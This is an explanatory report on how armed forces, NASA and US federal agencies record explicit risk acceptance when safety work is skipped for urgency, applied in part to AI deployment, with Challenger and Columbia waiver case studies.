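# Making explicit the risk accepted when safety is traded against urgency

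## What does it mean to accept a risk explicitly?

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to proceed despite a stated risk, made by a named person with the authority to do so. Armed forces, space agencies, medicines regulators and the operators of government computer systems all have procedures for it, because they repeatedly have to decide whether to proceed before a safety requirement is met, when waiting also has drawbacks. For example, a commander may need a vehicle before engineers have finished testing its brakes, or an agency may want to open an online service before its staff have fixed every weakness found in testing. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice when a competitor is about to release a comparable model and their own safeguards are not ready.

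Writing the decision down records who knew what and why they went ahead, though it does not reduce the danger. Other people can then check the reasoning, and someone has a duty to revisit it.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a faulty valve or a model that answers dangerous questions. *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for military equipment, calls the harmful event a "mishap". Severity is how much harm the mishap could do, from minor injury or damage up to death, and probability is how likely it is to occur. Risk combines the two, and the department uses a matrix to grade the combinations from Low to High.

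If people can put numbers on both the likelihood and the consequence of an accident, multiplying them gives the expected harm. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 20 people and a 1-in-50 chance of a single death both come to an expected 0.02 deaths. Because such different risks can have the same expected harm, NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) keeps three parts of a risk separate: the scenario leading from its source to the damage, the likelihood of that scenario, and its consequence.

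General management standards define risk more broadly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), an unaltered national edition of the international vocabulary ISO 31073, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers gains as well as losses. Under this vocabulary, taking an opportunity and not taking it are both sources of risk, so the assessment of an urgent decision should include the risk of delay.

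Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for every safeguard in place. The ISO vocabulary notes that it "can contain unidentified risk", but defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". Nobody can make an informed decision about a hazard that nobody has identified. People who sign under the words "residual risk accepted" therefore accept only the risk they have identified, and can only leave a margin for the rest.

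A safety margin is the gap between the expected state of a system and the point at which it becomes unacceptably dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes what this margin has to allow for under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: a model may become more capable after its assessment, testers may have missed some of its capabilities, and users may get round the safeguards. The paper finds that AI developers often leave such margins out. A decision to go early may use up margin without crossing any known danger line, which is easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks.

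A waiver is written permission not to meet a stated safety requirement. People often put it in the same document as a risk acceptance, but permission to depart from a rule is different from a decision to accept a danger. A project can get a waiver from a rule that hardly matters in its case, and a system that meets every rule still has residual risk that somebody must accept. At NASA, whoever is responsible for overseeing a requirement has the power to grant relief from it. The agency's *Waiver FAQs* explain that the next level up must also be told of a waiver because people there may have relied on the requirement, for instance in the risk analysis of a larger system, and those who waive it may not know this.

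How much risk is acceptable depends partly on who decides. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the acceptance authority, the office entitled to accept a risk of a given size, "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". That definition contains no number. Ziosi and colleagues describe safety standards elsewhere under which an organisation sets its criteria beforehand, compares the assessed risk with them, and keeps reducing and reassessing the risk until it meets them. Urgency interrupts this process before the risk meets the criteria.

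### Accepted, tolerated or unnoticed

Three army depots might all keep running vehicles with the same weak brake. The first has accepted the risk, because its commander has read the engineers' estimate, signed for the risk and set a date for the repair. The second tolerates the risk, in the everyday sense of putting up with it. The engineers' report has sat in a shared folder there since spring, and everyone who opened it assumed that someone else was responsible. (The ISO vocabulary uses "risk tolerance" for something more deliberate, a readiness to bear residual risk.) At the third, nobody has examined the brake, so nobody has noticed the risk.

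An unnoticed risk calls for tests, inspections and drivers who report odd behaviour, because signing a document won't reveal it. A tolerated risk is already known and needs only a decision. When somebody has accepted a risk, there is at least a person to ask if the estimate turns out wrong.

An unnoticed or accepted risk can also become a tolerated one. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, a page on a US defence purchasing site, quotes the military standard on what should happen after equipment enters service. Accident reports and user feedback may reveal a new hazard, or show that a known risk is higher or lower than people thought, and the responsible authority must then accept the revised risk. If nobody makes that second decision, the unnoticed risk becomes a tolerated one on the day the first report comes in. An accepted risk can become tolerated more slowly, as the person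 who signed changes jobs, the repair date passes, and people continue to live with the risk out of habit.

Under the ISO vocabulary, every accepted risk is subject to monitoring and review. NASA goes further by making one individual, never a committee, accountable for each acceptance. Each member of a committee can easily assume that another has read the file.

### When going early is worth it

Proceeding early makes sense only if the harm avoided by acting sooner exceeds the extra expected harm from the safety work left undone. Both are differences between proceeding now and waiting, so they exclude deaths that would happen either way.

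In an invented example, an army can field a new armoured vehicle now, or in three months, once engineers have tested a suspected brake fault. The old vehicle protects its crews poorly against mines, so fielding the new one now would prevent an expected 9 deaths over those three months. The brake fault would add an expected 2 deaths in the same period, so fielding early would save an expected net 7 lives.

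But the 2 is an estimate about brakes that nobody has tested. If the true figure is 10, five times the estimate, going early causes one more death than it prevents. The two choices break even at 9 deaths, or 4.5 times the estimate. An official who reads only "2 deaths" on the form cannot tell whether 10 is far-fetched or quite possible, so the record must state the uncertainty next to the estimate, along with the evidence for both.

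Stating the range need not block the decision. Suppose the engineers put the chance of the bad figure at one in four. The expected number of brake deaths is then 4 (three quarters of 2 plus one quarter of 10), well below the 9 deaths from waiting. Waiting would have the lower expected toll only if the chance of the bad figure exceeded seven in eight. People in a hurry sometimes leave the range out because they fear it will stop them, but here including it would have supported their case.

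NASA routinely asks engineers to describe the uncertainty in their likelihood estimates, because they must often make them without much statistical evidence. Deliberate acts are harder to assess because nobody can say with much confidence how often an adversary will attack. For these threats, NASA recommends estimating a conditional likelihood, which is roughly the chance of harm if someone attacks. This may be the only defensible estimate for a computer system or an AI model open to misuse.

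The vehicle example also shows why an acceptance needs an end date. The benefit of going early stops growing after three months, because by then an army that had waited would have its tested vehicles. But the brake deaths continue until someone repairs the brakes. At the same rate, they reach 9 after thirteen and a half months, which cancels out the benefit of starting early.

Another difficulty is that risks judged acceptable one at a time can add up to an unacceptable total. Suppose the army skips five checks instead of one, each worth an expected 2 deaths, and five officials separately compare their own 2 with the same 9. All five sign, and together they accept 10 expected deaths, which is more than the 9. AI companies can make the same error, according to Ziosi and colleagues, because their published safety policies tend to judge risks one at a time and often address whether the total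 is acceptable only implicitly or not at all.

The same survey describes an established engineering principle close to the cost-of-delay comparison. Under this principle, "globally at least equivalent", a risk may be acceptable if someone has achieved an equal or greater risk reduction elsewhere. But that reduction may not protect everyone exposed to the risk. Better armour protects the crews, while failing brakes also endanger people on the road. The total would still be 7 lives saved even if everyone killed by brake failure were a pedestrian whom nobody had consulted. The calculation can be enough to rule out a decision, but it can't settle whether those pedestrians should carry the risk.

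### The authorization to operate

Before a US federal computer system goes live, a senior official must explicitly accept its risk by issuing an "authorization to operate". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the government's guidance on computer security, including this procedure. Its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) defines the authorization as an official's decision to let the system operate and to "explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. Another entry in NIST's glossary states that by accrediting a system, "a manager accepts the associated risk", so the signature counts as acceptance even if the manager has not read the file.

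Assessors start the file by testing the system's controls (safeguards such as access limits) and reporting the deficiencies. The system's owner may dispute a finding in an addendum but cannot alter it. If the owner repairs something, the assessors add the result of the retest and leave the original result in place, so later readers can see both the deficiency and the outcome of the repair. The owner then writes a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the weaknesses to fix, the tasks involved, the resources they need and the scheduled completion dates. This plan goes to the authorizing official with the assessment reports, the security and privacy plans and a summary.

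Staff may help with the analysis, but NIST does not let the official delegate the acceptance. The decision comes with terms and conditions, an expiry date and, where useful, a list of events that would trigger a review. In one of the framework's examples, an agency needs to test a system in its real setting before all the controls are in place. The official can authorize the system for only as long as the test takes, limit the number of users, the hours of use or the functions available, and require extra logging.

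If the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately, the official refuses authorization, and a system already in operation has to stop. The official can also withdraw an authorization if the owner breaks its conditions. An official who takes over the post reviews the documents and signs the authorization again if the risk is acceptable. The new official can instead start a new authorization process or set new conditions, but new conditions do not extend the old expiry date.

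This is much stricter than noting in a memo that management is aware of the issue, but it has weaknesses. A deficiency that the official accepts as residual risk needs no entry in the plan of action, so it may have no task or completion date. It stays in the assessment reports, where somebody is supposed to monitor it, and this is where an accepted risk is most likely to become a merely tolerated one. An agency with a mature monitoring programme may also replace the expiry date with periodic reviews and decide how formally the official must renew the acceptance. Frequent reviews can catch more than a distant expiry date would, provided that the official looks at the monitoring results. NIST also permits several officials to accept a risk jointly, which NASA does not allow.

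NIST's guidance has another gap, which matters more for decisions under time pressure. NIST tells officials to balance security against the needs of the mission, but its list of what the authorization decision must contain does not include the consequences of waiting. In the vehicle example, an official following that list would record the 2 but not the 9, and nobody could later check whether 9 was a fair number.

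### The questions a record must answer

An acceptance record for an urgent decision needs both sides of the comparison, and enough about people and dates for someone to reopen it. For the invented vehicle, a usable record could be as short as this:

| Question | Answer in the invented example |
|---|---|
| What is unmet? | The requirement to test the brakes under full load on steep descents |
| How large is the risk? | An expected 2 extra deaths in three months; the engineers cannot rule out 10, having only data from a lighter vehicle |
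| Why now? | Three more months with the old vehicle would cost an expected 9 deaths from mines |
| Who bears it? | The crews, and other people on the roads they use |
| Who signed? | One general, by name, with authority over risks of this size |
| Under what conditions? | A speed limit, no mountain routes, and a report to the general on every brake failure |
| Until when? | The end of the brake tests or three months from fielding, whichever comes first; after that the vehicles stop unless the general signs again |

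## How do armed forces decide who may accept a risk?

Armed forces require more senior officials to accept larger risks. In the US military, the manager of a weapons programme can accept a small risk, but only an armed service's most senior acquisition official can accept a large one. This works only if engineers in different programmes grade risks in the same way, so the Department of Defense prescribes a common method in its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E.

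### Severity, probability and the matrix

An engineer who has found a hazard first asks how bad the resulting accident could be. The standard has four severity categories, with criteria for injury, financial loss and environmental damage. Meeting any one of a category's criteria is enough to place the accident in that category.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
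| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

The top severity category has no upper limit, so a fault that could kill one driver and a fault that could sink a ship with 200 people aboard are both catastrophic. If they are equally likely, they get the same grade.

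The engineer then estimates how likely the accident is. The mandatory part of the standard describes the probability levels mostly in words, and an optional appendix gives example numbers. The matrix combines probability with severity:

| Probability | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
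| Probable | From 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | From 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | From 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Another level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never move a hazard to that level. A potentially fatal hazard that still exists is therefore at least a medium risk, however unlikely the accident.

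Engineers are supposed to reduce a risk before anyone accepts it, and the department ranks the ways of doing so by effectiveness. The best is a design without the hazard, followed by a design change that makes the accident less likely or less severe, then devices that interrupt the accident, then warning systems. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the department advises against relying on them alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. People in a hurry tend to use these last measures, because a redesign takes months and a commander can order a speed limit in an afternoon. The speed limit and the ban on mountain routes in the invented vehicle record are both of this kind.

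### What a skipped inspection does to the grade

Suppose a truck's steering has a fault that could kill the driver, and engineers estimate the chance of that at 1 in 2,000 over the truck's life. The severity is rated catastrophic and the probability remote, which makes the risk serious. The army then skips an inspection that would have caught worn parts, and the chance rises to 1 in 200. The probability is now rated occasional, which makes the risk high.

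The tenfold increase changes the grade only because it crosses the line at 1 in 1,000. The remote band runs from 1 in a million to just under 1 in 1,000, so the probability of a fatal fault could rise more than 800-fold, from 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 1,100, and the risk would still be graded serious. A slight further rise, to 1 in 900, would make it high. An official who sees only the grade cannot tell how much risk a shortcut has added, so the record needs the probability estimates from before and after the shortcut.

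The grade also depends on which exposure the engineers use. The appendix defines frequency as the expected number of accidents during a specified exposure, which can be one item's life, an hour of flight, a mile of driving or several other things. If each truck lasts 10,000 driving hours, a lifetime accident chance of 1 in 2,000 is 1 in 20 million per hour. Skipping the inspection raises this to 1 in 2 million per hour, but both rates are improbable, so the risk remains medium. Over the life of a fleet of 500 trucks, the engineers would expect 0.25 accidents even with the inspection, which is frequent and makes the risk high.

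The same steering fault can thus be rated medium, serious or high even when everyone follows the procedure. To guard against this, the department requires every programme to document the numerical definitions it uses and to get formal approval for any departure from the standard categories or matrix. A reader checking a risk acceptance should look at the unit of exposure first.

### Who signs, and who has to agree

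The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, sets out who may accept each level of risk. The program manager, who runs the development of one system, accepts medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the level of the program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who heads acquisition for a service, or to the defense acquisition executive, whose authority covers the whole department.

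In the steering case, if the inspection is skipped, the component acquisition executive must sign for the risk instead of the program executive officer. Anyone who wants to skip it to save a few weeks must therefore persuade an official who is further removed from the programme's schedule.

Since March 2007, the department has required the signature accepting a risk to come before the hazard exposes any people, equipment or part of the environment. This rule protects test crews, who use the equipment first, as well as the troops who later receive it.

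For serious and high risks, the acceptance authority also needs the formal agreement of a "user representative". When equipment enters service, this is a command or agency designated to represent its users. For a test or demonstration, it is whichever organisation is responsible for the people and equipment exposed. The representative must be equal in rank to the person accepting the risk, because a junior officer would find it hard to refuse a senior official. Because the troops will bear the risk rather than the acquisition staff, this step lets the users' side block an acceptance.

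A command can speak for its drivers, but nobody in the procedure represents other people at risk, such as pedestrians on the roads those drivers use.

The rules are still in force, although some names have changed. The 2012 text of the standard refers to another instruction, 5000.02, for the signing offices. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists an amended edition from September 2023 as current, and that edition refers more generally to the 5000 series. The instructions page of *DoW Issuances*, published by the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), has entries up to August 2026 and shows no change to 5000.88.

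The Air Force renamed its program executive officers "portfolio acquisition executives" from 4 July 2026, according to its notice *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives these executives the authority to move money and adjust a system's features "to deliver on time and under budget". The official who signs for serious risks is therefore also responsible for the schedule. This was probably true of the old post too, but the strategy makes the pressure to deliver on time more explicit, so the user representative's agreement matters more.

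### When a signature stops being enough

An acceptance covers a particular version of the equipment in a particular event, such as a test, a demonstration or entry into service, so one system may need several acceptances. For example, a general's acceptance of the steering risk for a two-week trial does not cover five years of patrols.

Once the equipment is in use, accident reports or changes in its hardware, software, users or missions can reopen the decision to accept a risk. The programme office has to watch for such changes. If the army bolts heavier armour onto the trucks, the load on the steering changes, and engineers must reconsider the estimate of 1 in 2,000. If the new estimate is higher, the risk must be accepted again at the level its new grade requires.

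A hazard tracking system records each hazard, the risk estimates, the measures chosen, the evidence that they work and every risk acceptance. The government keeps the supporting documents for the life of the equipment. A local safety rule for the Air Force's main acquisition centre, the Department of the Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023), adds a database in which headquarters can see the current status of risks accepted at the two upper levels.

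However, a military risk acceptance has no general expiry date under the standard, unlike a federal authorization to operate, which normally expires on a stated day. The acceptance lasts until somebody notices a change. If the worn steering parts never cause a reported accident, it can stay valid for as long as the truck is in service.

### When the skipped work is a software test

For software, the department does not estimate probability in the usual way, because a program written for one weapon has no history comparable to the counts engineers can make of broken steering parts. The standard instead combines the severity of the possible accident with the amount of control the software has.

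Software ranges from having no safety role to controlling dangerous hardware with no possibility of safe intervention before an accident. Its degree of control and the severity of the harm it could cause together determine how much checking it needs. If it has full control and could kill someone, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and then run in-depth safety tests.

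If the programme leaves out any of those tasks for such software, the software's contribution to the system's risk is graded high. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal request for somebody to accept a high risk, and must document the choice. For less critical software, the automatic grade is serious, medium or low. Because the omission itself sets the grade, a team in a hurry cannot use the lack of known problems to argue that the risk is small.

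This is one of the standard's most useful ideas for AI, because it covers cases where nobody has a defensible number. The prescribed tasks suit AI less well. Reading the code of a conventional steering controller shows what it will do, but reading a machine-learning system's code reveals much less, because most of the system's behaviour comes from its training.

### Buying equipment for an urgent need

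The procedure described so far assumes that engineers have time to finish their work. The department has a faster route, called urgent capability acquisition, for equipment that troops need within two years. The Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) reprints the department-wide instruction on this route, with the Air Force's own additions.

The process starts when a commander states an urgent operational need. The Joint Staff must confirm the need if it is joint, and otherwise the service concerned does. The "milestone decision authority", the official who decides whether a programme may move to its next stage, then makes the main decisions.

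This official can approve a short test plan in place of the usual master plan, and can tailor or waive regulatory requirements. The equipment can also go to the troops even if it has known defects, including safety defects. After consulting the users and the body that confirmed the need, the official decides which defects the programme must fix first and which risks are acceptable. The Secretary of Defense or the Deputy Secretary can sometimes waive a law or regulation that is in the way.

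The program manager must still document the safety risks of each option, somebody must assess the equipment's performance and safety, and computer systems need an authorization to operate. The equipment must also come with information about its known hazards and the accident risks officials have accepted, so the troops can adapt their tactics.

The program manager must also analyse the operational risk to the requesting commander if nothing effective arrives in time. NIST's prescribed contents for an authorization decision do not include this risk of delay. A reader of an urgent acquisition file should be able to find both the risk of proceeding and the risk of delay.

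The rules on who may sign are less reassuring. The instruction allows approval authority to be delegated to whatever level gets equipment into the field quickly. In the Air Force, a program executive officer can hold the decision for smaller programmes and delegate it in writing to any authorised individual, who cannot delegate it further. This route therefore allows urgency to lower the level of sign-off, whereas a skipped safety task can raise it under MIL-STD-882E.

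The urgent instruction neither repeats nor cancels the signing levels in 5000.88. The natural reading is that the milestone authority decides which defects can wait, and the component acquisition executive still signs for any high risk that results. But the instruction also lets the milestone authority decide "what risks can be accepted", and a hurried office could take that to mean the executive's signature isn't needed.

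Under this route, the service or agency responsible must appoint an official within a year of the equipment entering service to recommend whether to scrap it, keep it for the current conflict or turn it into a regular programme. The official considers accident data, among other things. The head of the service or agency has four months after receiving the recommendation to decide.

The one-year limit applies to appointing the official, and the instruction sets no deadline for finishing the analysis. A decision to keep the equipment for the conflict must be renewed and documented at least every two years, with no limit on the number of renewals. In a long war, an emergency purchase could stay in use for a decade on about five renewals. That is still better than an open-ended acceptance, because each renewal requires a new decision.

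### Releasing equipment and approving missions in the US Army

The US Army requires a further approval, called materiel release, between buying equipment and handing it to units. Full release means the equipment is safe and suitable for its task, and the Army is ready to support it with parts and training. Army Regulation 770-3 also provides for two weaker forms of release.

A program manager can ask for a conditional release when equipment does not meet every requirement. The request sets out the shortcomings, the restrictions on use and a "get-well plan" for correcting them. The Army's release authority signs, and the receiving command must agree to the conditions. The conditional status ends when the program has met the outstanding requirements and obtained full release.

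An urgent release starts with a request from a commander who needs the equipment for an operation. The Army can put off much of the normal testing and support planning, but it still needs a safety assessment, and the receiving command has to accept the known hazards and limitations. The release authority signs urgent releases too. An urgent release covers only the units and quantities in the request, so wider distribution needs another release. This limit ties the permission to the people who asked for it, which a calendar date alone would not do.

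Commanders also accept risks that have little to do with faulty equipment, such as sending a convoy out at night. They do not need the acquisition offices for this. The Army usually records these risks on DD Form 2977, the deliberate risk assessment worksheet.

For each task, the mission planner records the hazard, the initial risk, the measures to reduce it, who will carry them out, and the residual risk. The planner then gives the whole mission an overall risk level, which must be at least as high as that of the worst single hazard. A named commander of suitable rank approves or rejects the mission, and the riskiest missions normally go to a general.

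No one may use the worksheet to skip a safety requirement. It covers the mission described on it, and if the activity continues, later reviews are recorded on the same form. The worksheet has two gaps that matter for urgent decisions. The worst hazard sets the overall risk level, which can understate the combined risk of several moderate hazards unless the planner chooses to raise it. The form also has no box for the harm that postponing the mission would cause, so a commander may weigh that harm carefully and leave no record of it.

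### The British duty holder

British military aviation puts more weight on one person's continuing responsibility. It adopted its present system after an inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft. Under this system, a named officer called a "duty holder" is personally accountable for the safety of flying under his or her command. Duty holders serve at three levels: the delivery duty holder, typically a station commander or commanding officer; the operating duty holder above; and the senior duty holder at the head of the service.

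In the British procedure, each duty holder must be satisfied that the risk to life is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that reducing it further would take effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A duty holder who is not satisfied must stop the activity or refer the risk to the next level up. The operational side owns the risk for as long as the flying continues, whereas in the American procedure the acquisition side signs to accept the risk and the users agree.

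Each type of British military aircraft flies under a release to service, a document that sets the limits within which crews may operate it. Sometimes an operation requires something outside those limits, such as carrying a weapon before engineers have finished testing it on that aircraft. An operational emergency clearance can permit this on less evidence, or at a higher risk, than a normal clearance allows.

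The operating side has to show the need, and the engineers set out the evidence and the remaining hazards. The release authority then issues the clearance, and the duty holder decides whether the operation justifies using it. Crews cannot use the clearance for routine flying, and the justification ends when the emergency does. Because the engineers can describe the risk in advance, the only decision left under pressure may be whether the operation warrants it.

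### Waiving the review of an autonomous weapon

The US military has a separate rule for weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most of these weapons, and the exceptions include some defensive systems. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. It needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers consider, among other things, whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and whether the weapon has passed realistic tests.

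In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review, except for the legal review. The clause's strong point is that the department's second-highest official must sign the waiver. The directive's general rules on design and testing also still apply. But the clause doesn't define urgency, set an end date, or require an estimate of what the missing review might have found. A waiver could therefore satisfy the directive and still leave most of the questions in a sound acceptance record unanswered.

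Whether a weapon needs the senior review, or a waiver of it, depends on whether it counts as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes disagreement about what the term means and argues for updating the definitions. An official who classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous avoids the review without requesting a waiver, so there is no waiver on file for anyone to question later.

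The directive was still in force in mid-2026. The directives page of the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, which has entries up to June 2026, lists it as issued on 25 January 2023 and shows no change. Congress may add to it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the panel's approval in July, though this does not make the rules law.

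### The January 2026 memorandum

The broader policy on military AI now favours speed. Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Department of War's AI strategy in a memorandum dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

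Hegseth orders the department to be able to put the newest AI models into use within 30 days of their public release. Officials must approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" and remove "blockers" in areas including authorizations to operate, testing and certification. The memorandum also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Governments rarely state this trade-off so openly, and Hegseth may be right about particular systems. A tool that detects incoming drones could save more lives in three months of early use than its errors would take. The armoured vehicle comparison worked the same way, but it needed two estimates for one vehicle over one period. The memorandum contains no estimates, and it applies one conclusion to systems as different as chatbots for three million military and civilian staff and AI agents for planning and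 carrying out attacks. The consequences of a mistake may range from an afternoon wasted by an office chatbot to deaths caused by an agent that helps choose targets.

The memorandum states priorities and does not claim to accept the risk of any particular system, but officials may treat it as if it did. A program manager could cite its sentence about imperfect alignment instead of providing an estimate, and no one more senior would have signed to accept the specific risk. The memorandum calls for "single accountable leaders" for its main projects, but it makes them accountable for timelines and measurable results. The metrics it requires cover speed of deployment, use, effect on missions and the objectivity of models, but not accidents or near misses.

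The new board's power to waive non-statutory requirements may well cover parts of Directive 3000.09, the system safety standard and the signing levels in 5000.88, since these are all departmental rules. The memorandum does not mention the directive, so it is unclear whether the board could waive a review that the directive reserves for the Deputy Secretary. The memorandum also does not require the board to record the size of the added risk, who would bear it or when a waiver ends. The department's urgent acquisition route is also designed for speed, but it requires more than the memorandum does.

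Later decisions have followed the memorandum's direction. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a Navy AI strategy repeats the trade-off between slowness and imperfect alignment. It also reports that 1.5 million people used the department's generative AI platform daily in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch the previous December. That same June, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In November, Hegseth addressed the slow approval of counter-drone weapons in a memo (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

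## What happens to waivers after they are signed?

Most of the public evidence about old waivers and risk acceptances comes from inquiries into accidents. In the four American cases below, officials had known about a weakness for months or years, had a procedure for accepting it, and let flights or voyages continue while it remained.

### Challenger and the launch constraint

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each joint had a main rubber O-ring and a backup to hold the gas in. Since 1977, NASA had required most shuttle systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the shuttle could still end its mission safely after a failure.

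An engineer at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, warned in 1977 that pressure could bend the joint open and cause a leak. Five years later, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might stop working when the joint opened. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, they reclassified the joint in December 1982 as a single point of failure that could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. It no longer met the fail-safe rule, so it needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that launch go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

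NASA's waiver accepted a joint without a dependable backup, but some of the people behind it thought the backup would nearly always work. Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle programme's manager, testified that he had expected the backup ring to work unless the parts of a joint fit together unusually badly. Neither the waiver nor the official list of critical parts mentioned this view. Marshall and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, went on citing the backup ring as a reason to tolerate damage to the main one.

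Engineers originally expected no damage to either ring. When hot gas began to erode the main rings, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA was relying on a safety margin of about 5%. Then, on a shuttle flight in April 1985, a main ring where the nozzle joins the booster lost 0.171 inches. That ring had never sealed, and only the backup ring, which also eroded, had held the gas in.

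Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded in July 1985 with a "launch constraint". Under Marshall's rules, this barred further launches until engineers had fixed the problem or could show that it would not occur on the next flight. But Mulloy had the authority to waive it, and did so for six flights in a row. Five of the six came back with heat marks or damage on a booster seal.

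The justification for flying was a leak test at higher pressure, which would reveal a main ring that could not seal. The test also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas, and NASA and Thiokol knew that such holes could increase erosion. Problems with the nozzle seals affected 12% of flights at the original test pressure and 88% at the higher pressure.

The constraint covered only the nozzle joint, but Challenger's leak came from a joint between two booster segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the segment joints too. She pointed out that if the erosion prediction had failed for the nozzle, the similar prediction for the other joints was also suspect. Mulloy replied that engineers had blamed the nozzle failure on the weaker leak test, and that the other joints were already getting the stronger one.

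In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request at Thiokol, told the commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." Russell recalled that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. Staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called the closure an error and testified that the constraint had still applied to that flight and that he had waived it again. The commission found no record of that waiver.

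The Rogers Commission found that Jesse Moore, who was in charge of the final readiness review, and Arnold Aldrich, by then the programme's manager, knew nothing of the constraint or the six waivers. Other information had also been lost on its way up. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of the seals was cut to a single chart before it reached headquarters, losing a warning about cold weather. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (around 0°C) at launch, 22°F colder than on any earlier flight.

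Headquarters did receive a briefing on the erosion in August 1985, which the commission considered detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But its conclusion was that it was safe to continue flying, so news of the waivers alone might not have stopped the launch. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts, including that Thiokol's engineers had objected to launching in the cold.

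NASA redesigned the joint and set up a headquarters safety office in July 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that this brought little independence, because the office had no direct authority over safety work across the agency and safety staff at the space centres still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

### Columbia and the 3,233 waivers

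The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had damaged its left wing during launch. NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. But debris on Columbia's first flight, in 1981, did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. Foam losses continued for the next two decades.

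After one such foam loss in 1992, one NASA office recorded the damage as an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that foam was not a safety issue. NASA's definition of an accepted risk required the circumstances to be well understood and unlikely to recur. Foam loss did not meet that definition, because engineers did not fully understand why the foam came off and it kept coming off.

In October 2002, a shoebox-sized piece of foam hit one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required someone to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the programme's managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause. The answer was due on 5 December, although the next shuttle was to launch on 10 November. The deadline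 later slipped until after Columbia's flight as well.

Managers formally accepted the foam risk at the readiness review on 31 October 2002 and signed the certificate for the November flight. The tank project told them that the design of the foam ramp had not changed, which was false. NASA's safety office put the chance of foam staying on that part of the tank at 99%. The board later found that foam had come off there on 7 of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell, or about one in ten, including two cases that NASA had missed.

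The review documents for Columbia's last flight do not mention the October foam loss. The programme's rules required a discussion of unresolved anomalies, but not of unfinished actions. In October, managers had labelled the foam loss an action, the weaker of the two categories, so it did not have to be discussed in January.

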